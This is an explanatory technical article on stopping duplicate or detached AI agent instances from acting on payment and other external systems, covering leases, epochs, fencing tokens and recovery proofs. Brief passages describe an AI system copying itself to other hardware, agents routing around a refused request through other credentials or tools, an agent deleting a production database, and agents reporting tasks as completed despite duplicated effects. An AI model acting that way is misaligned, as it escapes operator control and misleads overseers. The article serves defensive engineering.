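# Preventing duplicate or detached AI agent instances from acting on external systems

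## What are duplicate and detached agent instances, and when do they matter?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model chooses a step, and the program carries it out through a tool such as a command line, a browser or a payment interface, then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own process, context (the text the model is working from) and credentials. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at the same time.

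For some jobs, the operator wants exactly one agent instance. A *duplicate* is a second instance working on such a job, and a *detached copy* is an instance that its deployment can no longer reach or stop. The deployment is the operator's whole system for running the agent, including the scheduler that starts and replaces instances and the records of which instance has which job.

Writers on AI identity disagree about what counts as a separate instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) ties an instance to a context window and an initial user, so asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance as the running software and model together with their state, memory and history, and treats a forked agent as a distinct instance with its own identifier. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability,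 uses the hypothetical case of an agent that spawns seventeen instances of itself to raise the question of whether they are one agent or seventeen. For controlling payments, the running process is the unit that matters, because seventeen processes can send seventeen payment orders regardless of how they are classified in law.

Most copies never interfere with each other. *IDs for AI Systems* treats instances as causally independent until they affect a shared entity, such as a user's bank account. An *authoritative action* is a call that changes an external system in the deployment's name, such as a payment, an email or a deletion. *Authority* is the deployment's current decision that a given instance may take such actions. A *credential* is a key, token or session that an external service accepts as proof of permission.

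### A refund paid twice

An online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer who paid €1,000 for an order has sent part of it back, and the agent must refund €400. Instance A starts the job and then stops responding. After a while, the scheduler starts instance B to replace it. Both instances have a working key to the payment service.

From that moment B is the current holder, the instance that has authority, and A is a superseded instance, but nothing inside A has changed. If A was only slow, it finishes its step a minute later and sends the refund. The payment service finds the key valid and pays. B sends its refund too, and the customer receives €800.

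*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of agent errors in which refunds are naturally idempotent, meaning that a repeat has no further effect. The €400 refund lacks this safeguard because it is partial, and two of them still total less than the customer paid.

The shop records which instance has authority over the job and can reassign it from A to B instantly. But A still has the credential in memory, and reassigning the job doesn't stop the other company from honouring it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates two questions that operators tend to conflate: who should be working on a job now, and whose writes a service may accept. A scheduler settles the first. The shop in this example has no way to settle the second, so the payment service relies on the key.

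People often talk about a credential as if it were the authority it represents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes tokens and access grants as the agent's authority over external resources. But it also lists tokens that outlive the consent behind them as a known failure, and reports almost no work on retiring tokens once their authority lapses. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Shared keys make the problem worse because nothing in the credential distinguishes A's request from B's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes an identifier for each instance, notes that the network address may not distinguish them either.

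### Four origins of a second copy

The refund example begins with the most common accident, in which a scheduler replaces a slow worker because it has stopped receiving signals from it and treats it as dead. A scheduler can only watch for signs that a worker is still running and give up after a set time. Kleppmann (2016), an essay on distributed locks, describes such a timeout as just a guess that something is wrong. The network may be slow, or the scheduler's clock may be off.

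Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can go through this whole sequence under its default settings. According to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, the controller marks a machine as unhealthy after 40 seconds without contact. Five minutes later, it marks the programs on that machine for eviction and starts replacements elsewhere. It does this only when a minority of machines lose contact; if most or all do, it cancels the evictions. Kubernetes lists the old programs as "Terminating", but they keep running until the machine reconnects because the order to stop cannot reach them. If the cut-off machine can still reach the payment service, instance A can still pay. Kubernetes' *Jobs*, the manual page for one-off tasks, warns that even when a task is set to run only once, the same program "may sometimes be started twice".

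Duplicates can also arise when a session is restored or retried, and these copies need not overlap in time. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, records of the agent's state that it can return to after an error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a restore rewinds the agent but not the outside world. If an agent makes a payment, crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, it has no memory of paying and pays again. Users of a dozen frameworks have reported repeated tool calls and related faults. A plain retry can cause the same problem without a checkpoint. Jarmak constructs a case in which a coding agent opens a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes) and crashes before recording that it did so. The scheduler then starts a second attempt, which opens another pull request. Operators also restore agents deliberately, usually for good reasons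 such as trying another approach. But a deliberate restore can be misused, and Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who rewinds an agent to the moment after a manager's approval and then uses the approval for something else.

Cloning copies a process or a whole virtual machine, either while it runs or from a saved image. It is nearly always deliberate. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that duplicates a running environment, including its processes, memory, files and internal network state, so that an agent can try several continuations in parallel. In one chip-design workflow, it cut the time to clone a session from 86.5 seconds to about one second. *TClone* (2026) does the same for an entire desktop session, including an open browser. In *Planarian* (2026), the original branch continues independently after the fork.

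Cloning an agent also copies any credentials in its memory or files, which the operator may not have intended. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the manual for a service that starts many small virtual machines from one saved image, tells developers that any identifier or secret created before the snapshot is shared by all the machines. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) distinguishes the problem that the saved memory contains valuable secrets from the problem that the clones lose the uniqueness they rely on to generate new identifiers and secrets of their own.

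Finally, a copy may keep running where the operator cannot reach it. The programs on the disconnected Kubernetes machine are in this position until the network recovers, so a detached copy is often just a superseded instance that the operator cannot reach. An instance on a lost laptop, or in a cloud account the operator can no longer access, may stay detached permanently. Detachment can also be deliberate: someone may take a copy of the agent together with its keys, or an AI system may copy itself to other hardware. In all these cases, the operator can no longer stop the process and can only act on the services it calls and the credentials it holds.

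### The main terms

A *lease* is a grant of authority that expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. A lease keeps a crashed instance from holding up work forever, but a paused instance may not notice that its lease has expired.

An *epoch* is a number that increases each time authority passes to a new holder. If A received the refund job under epoch 33, B receives it under 34. An instance can send its epoch with each request, and a service that has already received 34 can refuse any request with 33. An epoch used this way is called a *fencing token*.

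An *idempotency key* is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries out the request only once, even if it receives it more than once. If A and B send the refund under the same key, the customer gets €400, but if each instance generates its own key, the service treats the requests as separate and pays the refund twice.

A *bearer credential* works for anyone who presents it, like a door key. The shop's payment key is a bearer credential, so it works for A, B and any clone or thief that has the string.

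*Revocation* means withdrawing a credential, after which services should refuse it. Once the decision is made, it takes time for every service to start refusing the credential. If A and B share a key, revoking it to stop A also stops B.

A *gateway* is a trusted service that holds the real credentials and handles all of an agent's external calls. The instances then have no payment key to misuse, and the gateway can check whether the caller has authority before it forwards a request. This protects only against calls that go through the gateway. *LeaseGuard* (2026), a design for this kind of gateway, lists commands that an agent runs directly in a privileged shell among the actions that bypass its policy.

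### Reading, computing and writing

Not every duplicate needs these safeguards. Kleppmann distinguishes locks by what would happen if they failed. If a lock exists for efficiency, its failure means that two machines do the same computation and the cloud bill goes up by a few cents. If it exists for correctness, the result may be a corrupted file, lost data or the wrong dose of a drug. When two refund instances both calculate how much the shop owes, only efficiency suffers, and the shop can discard one answer. The duplication becomes a correctness problem when both instances send the money.

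Jarmak makes a similar distinction. A local assistant with one process and one person watching doesn't need these safeguards, because if the process dies, the person can restart it and is only inconvenienced. Distributed-systems failures appear once work has to continue after a process ends, several workers act on shared state, or outside services complete requests on their own schedule.

Jarmak also notes that a read-only identity limits what a process can change but not what it can disclose, since anything the agent reads may leave through its output. A detached copy with read-only access to the shop's customer records cannot pay anyone, but it could still leak those records.

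Some writes can be repeated without changing the result, such as marking a support ticket as closed, but a second email cannot be unsent. Undoing a duplicate write does not fully repair it either. Li scores a double charge as a duplicate even when the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

The outcome of a write is also less certain than that of a read. Suppose A sent its refund request and the connection timed out. Li shows that the timeout looks the same whether the service never carried out the request, carried it out and lost the reply, or has yet to process it. In the last case the request is *in flight*, sent but neither accepted nor refused. B can check the list of refunds, find nothing, and pay just before the service processes A's request. The agents are unlikely to tell the shop about the duplicate. In 90% of the episodes in Li's benchmark that ended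 with a duplicated effect, the agent reported the task as completed.

### What a language model changes

Schedulers replaced slow workers long before language models existed, and most of the remedies come from that older practice. These remedies fit agents less well, in part because an agent's steps take longer and vary more. An agent may spend minutes waiting for the model to answer or for a long-running tool to finish, which looks much like a crash from outside. A time limit short enough to detect dead workers promptly will also mark live agents as dead.

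An agent can stay alive after it replies because a command it started never finishes. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of a supervisor for agents on supercomputers. In one case, an agent ran the text-processing tool awk without giving it a file, so the command waited for input that never came. Hanging commands like this kept two agents in one run alive for 941 and 1,461 seconds after their replies. In the same tests, stop signals reached an agent but not the simulation job it had launched. The developers fixed both faults, but an operator who has not yet found such faults could easily believe that an instance is gone while part of it is still running.

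An agent also rewords its requests. Duplicate detection depends on a program sending the same request when it reruns from the same saved state, which a conventional program can usually do. Zheng and colleagues explain that even at the setting meant to make a language model's output repeatable, rounding differences in the graphics processors can change the text. In their example, an agent transfers $500, crashes, returns to its checkpoint and transfers $500 again under a new reference number it made up, so the bank treats it as a new transaction. Requests from instances A and B of the refund agent are even less likely to match, because B never saw A's wording.

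The last difference is in how agents and ordinary workers respond when a service refuses a request. An ordinary worker logs the error or retries up to a limit, but an agent has a goal and a set of tools, so it can try another way to reach the goal. If the payment service rejects A's request, A might issue a store credit, or email the finance department to ask for a bank transfer. A could do this without ill intent if it had been told to get the customer's money back and didn't know that B had taken over.

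The detours open to an instance depend on what it can reach. Jarmak gives the example of an agent that cannot delete a backup directly but could take on an administrator's role, edit an access policy, fetch a stored administrative token or ask a less restricted helper service to do it. Jarmak also relays a practitioner's self-reported account from spring 2026, so far only an anecdote, of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. According to the account, the backups could not be recovered because the same credentials gave access to both them and the database. For the shop, blocking A at the payment service therefore closes only one route, and the list of routes to close has to start from every credential A holds.

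## Why does a lease not guarantee that only one instance acts?

The shop could try to prevent the double refund by giving instance A a lease on the job and appointing B only after the lease expires. This works if A stops in time. But A can keep running after its lease expires, and it can't recall a refund it has already sent.

### How the original leases worked

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for a file server whose client machines keep local copies of files. When a client fetches a file, the server also sends it a lease, for example for 10 seconds. Until the lease expires, the client can use its copy without contacting the server, because the server delays any other client's write to the file until every leaseholder has approved it or the leases have expired. A crashed leaseholder can therefore delay a write only until its lease expires. After a lease expires, the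 client must renew it before using its copy again, and the renewal brings it any changes. If the server crashes, it must still honour the leases it granted, and the easiest way is to save the longest term and wait that long after restarting.

Client and server must agree closely enough on when the lease ends. Because the lease takes time to arrive and clocks differ, the client counts a shorter term than the server does:

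client's term = server's term − message delay − clock allowance

The message delay is the travel time plus the processing time at both ends. If the delay is 0.1 seconds and the clock allowance is 0.2 seconds, a client with a 10-second lease can rely on it for 9.7 seconds. If the delay and the allowance together exceed the length of the lease, the client has no usable lease.

The server's and client's clocks must run at nearly the same speed, with a known limit on the drift, but they can show different times because the server can send the lease as a duration. If the server's clock runs too fast or the client's runs too slow, the server may accept another client's write while the leaseholder is still using its old copy. The opposite errors only make the client renew too early.

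In this design, the server that grants the lease also stores the file, so it can hold back a write that a client sends late. In the refund example, the scheduler grants the lease, but the payment service moves the money and has no record of the lease.

### When the holder must stop

Since the payment service can't check the lease, safety depends on A. It must stop early enough that the service cannot accept anything from it after the lease expires. If A checks its lease before each refund, the last safe moment for that check is:

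expiry − longest pause before sending − longest delay until acceptance − clock allowance

If the lease lasts 30 seconds and the shop allows 2 seconds for a pause, 5 for delivery and 1 for clock error, A must not start sending a refund after second 22.

The calculation is reliable only if the limits used in it are accurate. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. With a delay that long, A can't safely send anything under a 30-second lease. The payment service may also keep a request in its own queue, and the shop can't control how long.

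Kubernetes builds a margin of this kind into its library for leader election, the process by which several copies of a program choose which one should act. By default, a leader that cannot renew its lease gives up after 10 seconds, while the other copies wait 15 seconds before taking over. According to Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), the ratio of these settings determines roughly how much faster one machine's clock can run than another's. A 30-second renewal limit and a 60-second wait allow one clock to run twice as fast as another. Even with this margin, the library does not guarantee that only one client acts as leader. *leaderelection* also warns developers to finish all the work a lease protects before releasing it early, since otherwise two processes may act at once. A should therefore not release its lease on the job while its refund is still being processed.

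### The refund under a 30-second lease

A receives a 30-second lease at second 0 and asks the model to work out the refund. The model call takes 50 seconds. A renews its lease only between steps, so the lease expires at second 30, and the scheduler appoints B at second 31. At second 50, A receives the model's answer and sends €400. B works through the same job and sends another €400.

Checking the lease just before sending would prevent this duplicate, because at second 50 A would find its lease expired and give up, but it would not prevent all duplicates. Suppose the model answers at second 28. A checks the lease, finds two seconds left and sends the refund request. The network delays the request, which reaches the payment service at second 33, after B has taken over. The same can happen if the operating system pauses A between the check and the send. Moving the check closer to the send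 shortens the delay between the check and the payment service's acceptance of the request, but some delay always remains because the two happen on different machines.

Kleppmann lists many ordinary causes of such pauses. A program may stop to clear unused memory, which has occasionally taken several minutes. It may wait for data from a slow disk or compete with other programs for the processor, or someone may send it a stop signal by accident. The database HBase once had a bug in which a client paused for longer than its lease and then went on writing.

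A could also renew its lease in the background while the model works. This solves the problem of the 50-second call, and an agent with long steps should probably do it. But background renewals only show that the process is running. An agent stuck on a command that never finishes, like the hung commands in the supercomputer tests, could keep its job indefinitely. Renewals also stop arriving if A loses its connection to the scheduler, even if A can still reach the payment service.

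However long the timeout, the scheduler can't tell from missed lease renewals, often called missed heartbeats, whether a worker is dead or just slow or disconnected.

Designers of distributed systems distinguish safety, meaning the system never does something wrong, from liveness, meaning the work eventually gets done. Kleppmann argues that only liveness should depend on timing, so that a late message may slow the system down but cannot cause a wrong decision. A system that relies on the lease alone makes safety depend on timing too.

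### The Redlock dispute

In 2016, Kleppmann and Salvatore Sanfilippo publicly disagreed about how far a lock with an expiry time can be trusted. Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, created Redis, a widely used system for keeping data in memory, and designed Redlock, a method for locking with it.

A lock on a single Redis server is lost if that server fails, so Redlock typically uses five independent servers, and a client holds the lock once it obtains it on at least three. The client measures how long this takes and subtracts that time, plus a small allowance for clock drift, from the lock's term. If a 30-second lock takes 2 seconds to obtain and the allowance is 0.3 seconds, the client has 27.7 seconds to work. Antirez's *The Redlock Algorithm* states that the guarantee of a single holder applies only if the client finishes within that time.

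Kleppmann objected that Redlock provides no fencing token, since the random value attached to each lock can't be used to tell which of two locks is newer. He also objected that Redlock is safe only if network delays, pauses and clock errors are all small compared with the lock's term. In one of his examples, a client obtains the lock on servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so the lock there expires early, and another client obtains it on servers 3, 4 and 5. Both clients now have locks from a majority of the servers. In another example, a client pauses while the servers' replies are in transit and resumes after the locks have expired.

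antirez (2016) replied that the second clock reading deals with the paused client, which would see that too much time had passed and discard the lock. A pause can do harm only after that reading, and then it affects every lock with an expiry time. On clocks, he argued that the machines only need to count seconds at about the same rate, for example to within 10%. Administrators can avoid jumps by not resetting clocks by hand and by configuring time synchronisation to make gradual corrections. He did concede that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock, one that never jumps.

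He was less persuaded by fencing tokens. He asked why anyone would need a strong lock if the resource can already reject outdated writes. In his view, people need locks most when they have no other control over the resource, such as when a program calls another company's service. He also suggested that Redlock's random value could serve as a token. The client would store its value in the resource before starting, and its final write would go through only if that value was still there.

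antirez is right about the client that pauses while obtaining the lock, because Redlock's published steps include the second clock reading. Kleppmann's clock-jump example did apply to Redis at the time, and antirez's concession addresses most of it. But they barely disagree about the case that matters for the refund, a client that pauses after obtaining the lock. antirez accepts that such a client may act too late, and his defence is that other locks have the same weakness.

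His point about outside services applies to the shop. The payment service doesn't check who has the lock, so the shop would like the lock to be enough on its own, but Redlock can't stop a late refund. His random-value method doesn't help either, because the payment service would have to compare the values, much as it would with fencing tokens.

Kleppmann stood by his conclusion that systems needing correctness should use both fencing tokens and a consensus system, in which several servers agree on each decision. Later tests of etcd, a consensus system, showed why the tokens are necessary. Jepsen's *etcd 3.4.3* (2020) reports no problems with ordinary reads and writes, but calls etcd's locks "fundamentally unsafe" because they cannot guarantee a single holder when network delays have no limit. A bug, since fixed, made the problem worse. The etcd team agreed that a paused or disconnected holder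 might use a resource at the same time as its replacement unless something checks the equivalent of a fencing token. A better lock service therefore keeps a more reliable record of who has the lease but does not stop the old holder from acting.

### Model calls that outlast the timer

In the 2016 examples, a long pause is an accident, but an agent spends most of its time waiting even when everything works. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) measured agents on an Amazon service that waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each model reply and then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. A typical call therefore fits easily within a 30-second lease, but the lease can expire during an unusually slow call or over about eleven typical calls in a row without a renewal.

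Long replies can also use up a lease's time. In coding experiments in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 produced about 115 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that speed, a 3,450-token reply takes 30 seconds, and a reply at the experiments' 16,000-token limit would take over two minutes, although no run reached that limit.

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) reports locks that expired before the model had finished responding. The system lets several agents edit shared documents and gives one agent at a time an exclusive lock, for 30 seconds by default. In tests on throttled cloud machines, model responses took more than 20 seconds under load, and when the lock expired first, the system went back to the last saved version and discarded a valid edit. Parakhin observed this consistently but gives no rates, and has no principled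 way to choose the timeout without knowing how model response times are distributed. The system could discard the late edit because the service that granted the lock also controlled the documents, as in Gray and Cheriton's design. A payment service that did not check the lock would have accepted the late request.

Longer leases can delay other agents. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that databases typically hold locks for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while the model works. Every other agent that needs the same object has to wait, and agents can easily end up waiting for each other. The alternative is to let them all proceed and check for conflicts at the end, but an agent that fails the check must redo all its model calls.

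A slow model call can also cause an agent to act on outdated information. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models an agent's operation as a generation phase, in which the agent plans its writes, and then a write phase. When A sends its refund at second 50, it is carrying out a plan based on what it knew at second 0. If B has already paid the refund in the meantime, A's plan is wrong, even though it was reasonable when the call began.

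Jarmak concludes that a lease is not write authority. When a lease expires, the scheduler may give the work to another worker while the old one is still running. A paused process can resume, a broken connection can recover, and a write sent before the lease expired can arrive afterwards. Checking the worker's status when assigning the job doesn't solve this, because the scheduler's record of which workers are alive may be wrong. Jarmak therefore puts the check where the write takes effect, so that the service, or a gateway in front of it, can refuse writes from an old epoch.

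### What leases are good for

Leases are still the usual way to recover abandoned work. antirez calls a lock with no expiry time "basically useless", because a crashed holder would never release it.

Recovery works better if the scheduler clearly records what expired. Jarmak recommends marking a timed-out attempt as failed and holding any tasks that depend on it. The retry should count as another attempt at the same task. If the shop recorded B's refund as a new task, it would be harder to see later that A and B had been trying to pay the same €400.

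Leases also avoid wasted effort, since no other instance needs to spend money on model calls for the refund while A has the job. Kleppmann considers a single Redis server good enough for locks used only for efficiency, as long as the code makes clear that the locks are only approximate.

The operator can then choose the lease length by comparing the drawbacks of shorter and longer leases. Gray and Cheriton estimated that, for files that clients didn't share, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to 10% of what it would be if clients checked on every read. Longer leases brought little further benefit. For agents, a lease that is too short means paying for duplicate model calls, while one that is too long means a longer wait after a crash. The operator can run the refund agent on this basis until it is ready to send the payment.

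## How do fencing tokens and epochs shut out a replaced instance?

The payment service can't check A's lease, but it can compare the epochs that instances send with their requests and refuse a request if it has already seen a higher epoch for the same job.

Many third-party services have no field for an epoch and need other methods. In this example, the shop pays through its own payment database, which it can change to include one.

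### The algorithm

```
take_over(job, instance):          # in a durable store
    in one transaction:
        epoch[job]  = epoch[job] + 1
        holder[job] = instance
        return epoch[job]

handle(request):                   # at the payment service
    in one transaction:
        if request.epoch < highest[request.job]:
            refuse
        else:
            highest[request.job] = request.epoch
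            pay the refund
```

Say A received the refund job under epoch 7. When the scheduler replaces A at second 31, the store raises the epoch to 8 and gives that number to B.

The comparison and the payment must be one atomic step, so that nothing else can happen between them. Otherwise A's request could pass the comparison while 7 was still the highest epoch, wait in a queue while B paid, and then pay as well. The same gap made a last-moment lease check unsafe, but here it is inside the service. The service must also save the highest epoch to disk along with the payment. If it lost the number in a restart, it would accept A again.

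The check accepts requests with an equal epoch because one holder may need to send several. It therefore doesn't stop A from sending the same refund twice under epoch 7, and it can't distinguish A from a clone with the same epoch.

The program around the model should attach the epoch number that the instance received with the job. If A's payment tool instead looked up the job's current epoch just before sending, it would find 8, and A's late request would pass. The etcd source code includes a small demonstration of the mechanism with two programs, a client whose lease can expire and a storage service that validates version numbers.

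### Issuing the numbers

The store that issues epochs must make each new number higher than all earlier ones, even during network failures, according to a post antirez wrote after the Redlock dispute. The system may stop issuing numbers when it can't reach a majority of its servers, but it must not issue one that breaks this rule. Kleppmann explains that this is hard to add to Redlock because a counter on one Redis server is lost if that server fails, and counters on several servers drift apart, so issuing the numbers would probably require a consensus algorithm.

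Most organizations don't need to run one themselves. Jarmak considers a single durable database sufficient for a modest fleet of agents, as long as it records epochs in transactions and the record survives if the workers fail. The load is light because the database writes a new epoch only when a job moves to another instance. If the database goes down, no instance can take over a job until it returns, but the payment service can keep enforcing the epochs it has already received.

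A database that loses its latest writes can issue the same epoch twice. Suppose it copies its records to a standby server with a short delay, and it fails just after giving epoch 8 to B. The standby still has 7, so it gives 8 to a third instance, C. B and C now have the same epoch, so the payment service can't tell which is newer. The shop can prevent this by making the database wait for the standby to confirm each new epoch before handing it out. After restoring an old backup, the operator should raise every epoch well past any number the lost records could have contained. A shop that needs takeovers to keep working when a server is lost, but doesn't want to take these precautions itself, should use a consensus system.

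### From Chubby to Kafka

*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google's developers added this method to existing programs before it had its current name. To elect one server that may write to a file server, a developer needed to add only two statements and one parameter. The elected server acquires a lock and includes in each write the number of times that lock has been acquired. The file server refuses a write if its count is lower than the current one. Chubby puts the count in a *sequencer*, a short string that also contains the lock's name and whether it is held exclusively or shared. Burrows chose sequencers because they are needed only in requests that depend on a lock, whereas adding sequence numbers to every interaction in a large system would have taken a lot of work.

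Chubby also protects itself this way. Its servers elect a master, and each new master picks a new epoch number that clients must include in every call. The master can then reject old packets meant for its predecessor.

ZooKeeper, an open-source coordination service, numbers each change to its records. Kleppmann recommends using the change number, or the version number of the lock's record, as the fencing token.

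Raft, a consensus algorithm in which several servers keep identical logs under one leader, calls its epochs *terms*. Each election starts a new term, and every message carries its sender's term. A server rejects messages from an older term, and a leader that receives a newer term steps down. A new leader needs votes from a majority of the servers, so a majority has already received the new term by the time it becomes leader. The old leader can then no longer commit anything, because committing also requires a majority.

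Kafka, a system that passes streams of messages between programs, applies the idea to producers, the programs that write to it. A producer can register under a permanent name. If another producer registers under the same name, Kafka raises the epoch and refuses further transactions from the earlier one. The earlier producer gets an error that it must treat as final. The same rule suits agents well. When the payment service refuses A for having an old epoch, the program around the model should shut A down. If it passes the error to the model as an ordinary failure, A may look for another way to get the customer's money back.

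### When the new epoch arrives too late

The payment service has no record of epoch 8 until a request with that number reaches it. If B sends its refund request at second 45, the service pays €400 and records 8 as the highest epoch. When A's request arrives at second 50 with epoch 7, the service rejects it.

But suppose B's model call is slow and B doesn't send its refund request until second 60. When A's request arrives at second 50, the highest epoch the service has received is still 7, so it pays the refund. Ten seconds later it receives B's request with epoch 8, which is also valid, and pays again. The customer gets €800 even though every component followed the algorithm.

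Explanations of fencing usually show the favourable order, in which the new holder reaches the service before the old one tries to write again. In Kleppmann's example, the storage server has already processed a write with token 34 when the write with token 33 arrives. In the manual for Hazelcast, a system for sharing data and locks among machines, the new holder also passes its token to the outside service before the old holder wakes up. Comparing epochs guarantees only that the service never accepts a lower epoch after a higher one, so the service may still accept the old holder's writes after the scheduler appoints a new holder, until it receives the higher epoch.

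Chubby's sequencers allow both possibilities. A file server can check a sequencer against the highest one it has seen, which has the weakness just described. It can instead keep a connection to Chubby and check the sequencer against its local copy of the lock's state. Chubby delays a change until every client with a cached copy has discarded that copy or let its cache lease expire, so the server should learn of a new holder in time. But this makes the file server depend on the lock service, and relying on expiry again requires assuming something about how fast clocks run.

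A simpler remedy is for B to raise the epoch at the payment service before doing anything else. B sends a request that contains epoch number 8 and moves no money, then waits for confirmation. After that, the service rejects every request from A. B must then check which refunds the service has already paid for this job, because A's request may have arrived before the epoch went up.

| When epoch 8 reaches the service | Service's response to A at second 50 | What B does | Customer receives |
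|---|---|---|---|
| Second 45, with B's refund | Refuses | Has already paid | €400 |
| Second 60, with B's refund | Pays | Pays without looking | €800 |
| Second 32, in a separate request | Refuses | Finds no refund and pays | €400 |
| Second 52, in a separate request | Pays | Finds A's refund and stops | €400 |

When B raises the epoch in a separate step, it must check for A's refund afterwards. B will then find the refund if A's request reached the service before the epoch changed, and the service will refuse the request if it arrives later. If B instead checked at second 48, found nothing and raised the epoch at second 52, it would miss a refund A made in between and pay again.

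### Proofs about recovery

B can't skip the reading and work out from the shop's own records what A had done. Andreakis (2026) proves this in *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log*, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

In Andreakis's proof, a process logs the items it must send, sends each one to another system, and then saves a checkpoint to record how far it got. A crash can happen between sending and saving. The proof compares two possible crashes in a fixed procedure that handles two items. If the process crashes after the sixth step, it hasn't yet sent the second item. If it crashes after the seventh, the receiver has already accepted that item. In both cases the checkpoint is 1, and the sender's log, queue, acknowledgements and restart counter are also the same. Any recovery method that reads only these records must therefore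 do the same thing in both cases. If it sends the second item after the crash, it creates a duplicate in the second case, and if it doesn't, the item remains undelivered in the first.

Saving a checkpoint after every item doesn't solve this, because the gap then opens once per item. Andreakis's restart counter, the equivalent of the epoch, doesn't help if only the sender checks it. The theorem proves that such a method fails in at least one reachable case, but it doesn't measure how often a real shop would have problems.

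Recovery can work better if the receiver provides a list of everything it has accepted. B can then send only the owed refunds that aren't on the list. Andreakis proves that this delivers each item exactly once, provided the items have strictly increasing numbers in the sender's log and the list is complete and up to date, with no duplicates or premature entries already on it. A copy of the list that lags behind the original doesn't meet these conditions.

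This result assumes that the receiver accepts a request the moment the sender sends it. If requests can spend time in the network, A's refund may still be in flight when B reads the list, so reading it is no longer enough. Andreakis proves that no method of choosing what to resend can solve this if it can't see the requests in flight, so the receiver has to change what it accepts.

#### The arrival fence

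The *arrival fence* blocks late requests from a crashed process. In one atomic step, the receiver accepts the missing items from recovery and raises its threshold to one above the crashed process's number. It then rejects any requests from the crashed process that are still in flight. Each item up to the point that recovery covers is delivered exactly once.

The fence can also block useful work. Suppose A sent refunds for orders 1 and 2 before crashing, and recovery covers only order 1. A's request for order 2 is still on its way, and the fence refuses it. Without the fence, that request would have completed the order. The second customer gets nothing until someone sends the refund again. Andreakis points out that operators hear about duplicates from customers, while omissions tend to go unreported, so the shop should regularly compare the refunds it owes with those the payment service has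 made.

#### The claim fence

The *claim fence* is for two recovering workers running at the same time, such as B and a third instance, C, that the scheduler started because B seemed slow. Both can read the accepted list correctly, find the same refund missing and each send it. Andreakis considers pairs of workers without a fence, where each worker prepares one batch and sends it once. Even if both can read the whole state of the system, some order of events produces a duplicate or leaves the refund unpaid.

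With the fence, a worker first claims the job. In one atomic step, the claim raises the receiver's threshold to the worker's number, reads the accepted list and fixes the batch to send. The receiver accepts the batch only if no newer worker has raised the threshold since. This delivers each item exactly once as long as every worker follows the rules from the start and nobody adds an item to the part of the log under recovery between the claim and the sending. Ordinary deliveries must pause while a claimed batch is waiting, and the sender must keep each item in its log until the receiver accepts it.

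Andreakis gives counterexamples to two changes in the order of steps. If a worker does its job first and raises the threshold only when handing over, an earlier worker's batch can be accepted before the threshold rises. If a worker computes its batch before the claim and then raises the threshold, it shuts out its own batch.

An agent fits this scheme only loosely, because in the theorem the worker fixes its batch during the claim, while B may need a minute-long model call to decide what to send. The shop can have ordinary code record which refunds are missing at the moment of the claim, and leave the model to write the explanation to the customer. If the amount depends on the model's judgement, the order may change while the model is working, so B should check the order again before paying.

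Andreakis models the two fences separately, and no theorem combines them. The proofs also assume that each fence acts in a single step, so they don't cover a crash halfway through. A database transaction can provide such a step, but a series of calls to an outside service can't. Andreakis didn't verify any real broker or payment service, and reports that no independent expert had yet read the formal development.

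Andreakis also recommends testing systems that have a claim fence by pausing a worker, letting its replacement take over and finish, then resuming the first worker and checking that the receiver refuses its writes. That test covers only the case where the replacement finishes first. The shop should also resume A after the scheduler has appointed B but before B has paid. A system in which the receiver gets the new epoch only from B's refund would pass the first test and fail the second.

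### Cutting off the machine

Some resources can't compare epochs. A shared disk, for example, may accept writes from any connected machine. Operators of server clusters have long dealt with this by fencing the whole machine before they start a replacement.

With power fencing, the cluster software turns off the old machine using a remotely controlled power switch or a management chip that works independently of the machine's operating system. It waits for confirmation before starting the replacement. Storage fencing leaves the old machine running but cuts its access to the disk. The storage system may remove it from the list of machines allowed to write, or a network switch may close the port that connects it to the storage.

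Power fencing would work on the disconnected Kubernetes machine, because the power switch can turn the machine off without a response from it, as long as the switch's own connection works. If that connection has failed too, the cluster can't confirm that the machine is off, so it has to wait or have a person check. Starting the replacement anyway would mean assuming that the old machine has stopped, as with a timeout.

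Machine fencing turns off A's whole machine, which also stops every other agent running there. It can't recall a refund request that has already been sent, so B must still find out what the payment service did with it. In the cloud, the operator can ask the provider to stop the virtual machine, but this has the same two drawbacks. Neither method works on a machine that someone else controls.

Chubby has another option for servers that can't check sequencers. If a lock's holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby can keep the lock unavailable for a set time, at most one minute when Burrows was writing, so that late requests can arrive before another client can take the lock. Burrows calls this imperfect, and one minute would have been too short for the 90-second packet delays at GitHub.

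### Every service has to check

Epochs protect only the services that check them. If the shop's payment database rejects A's requests but its store-credit system doesn't check epochs, A can still issue €400 in credit. For a coding agent, Jarmak lists three places that need the check: the branch that receives the code, the record of completed work, and the component that calls outside systems.

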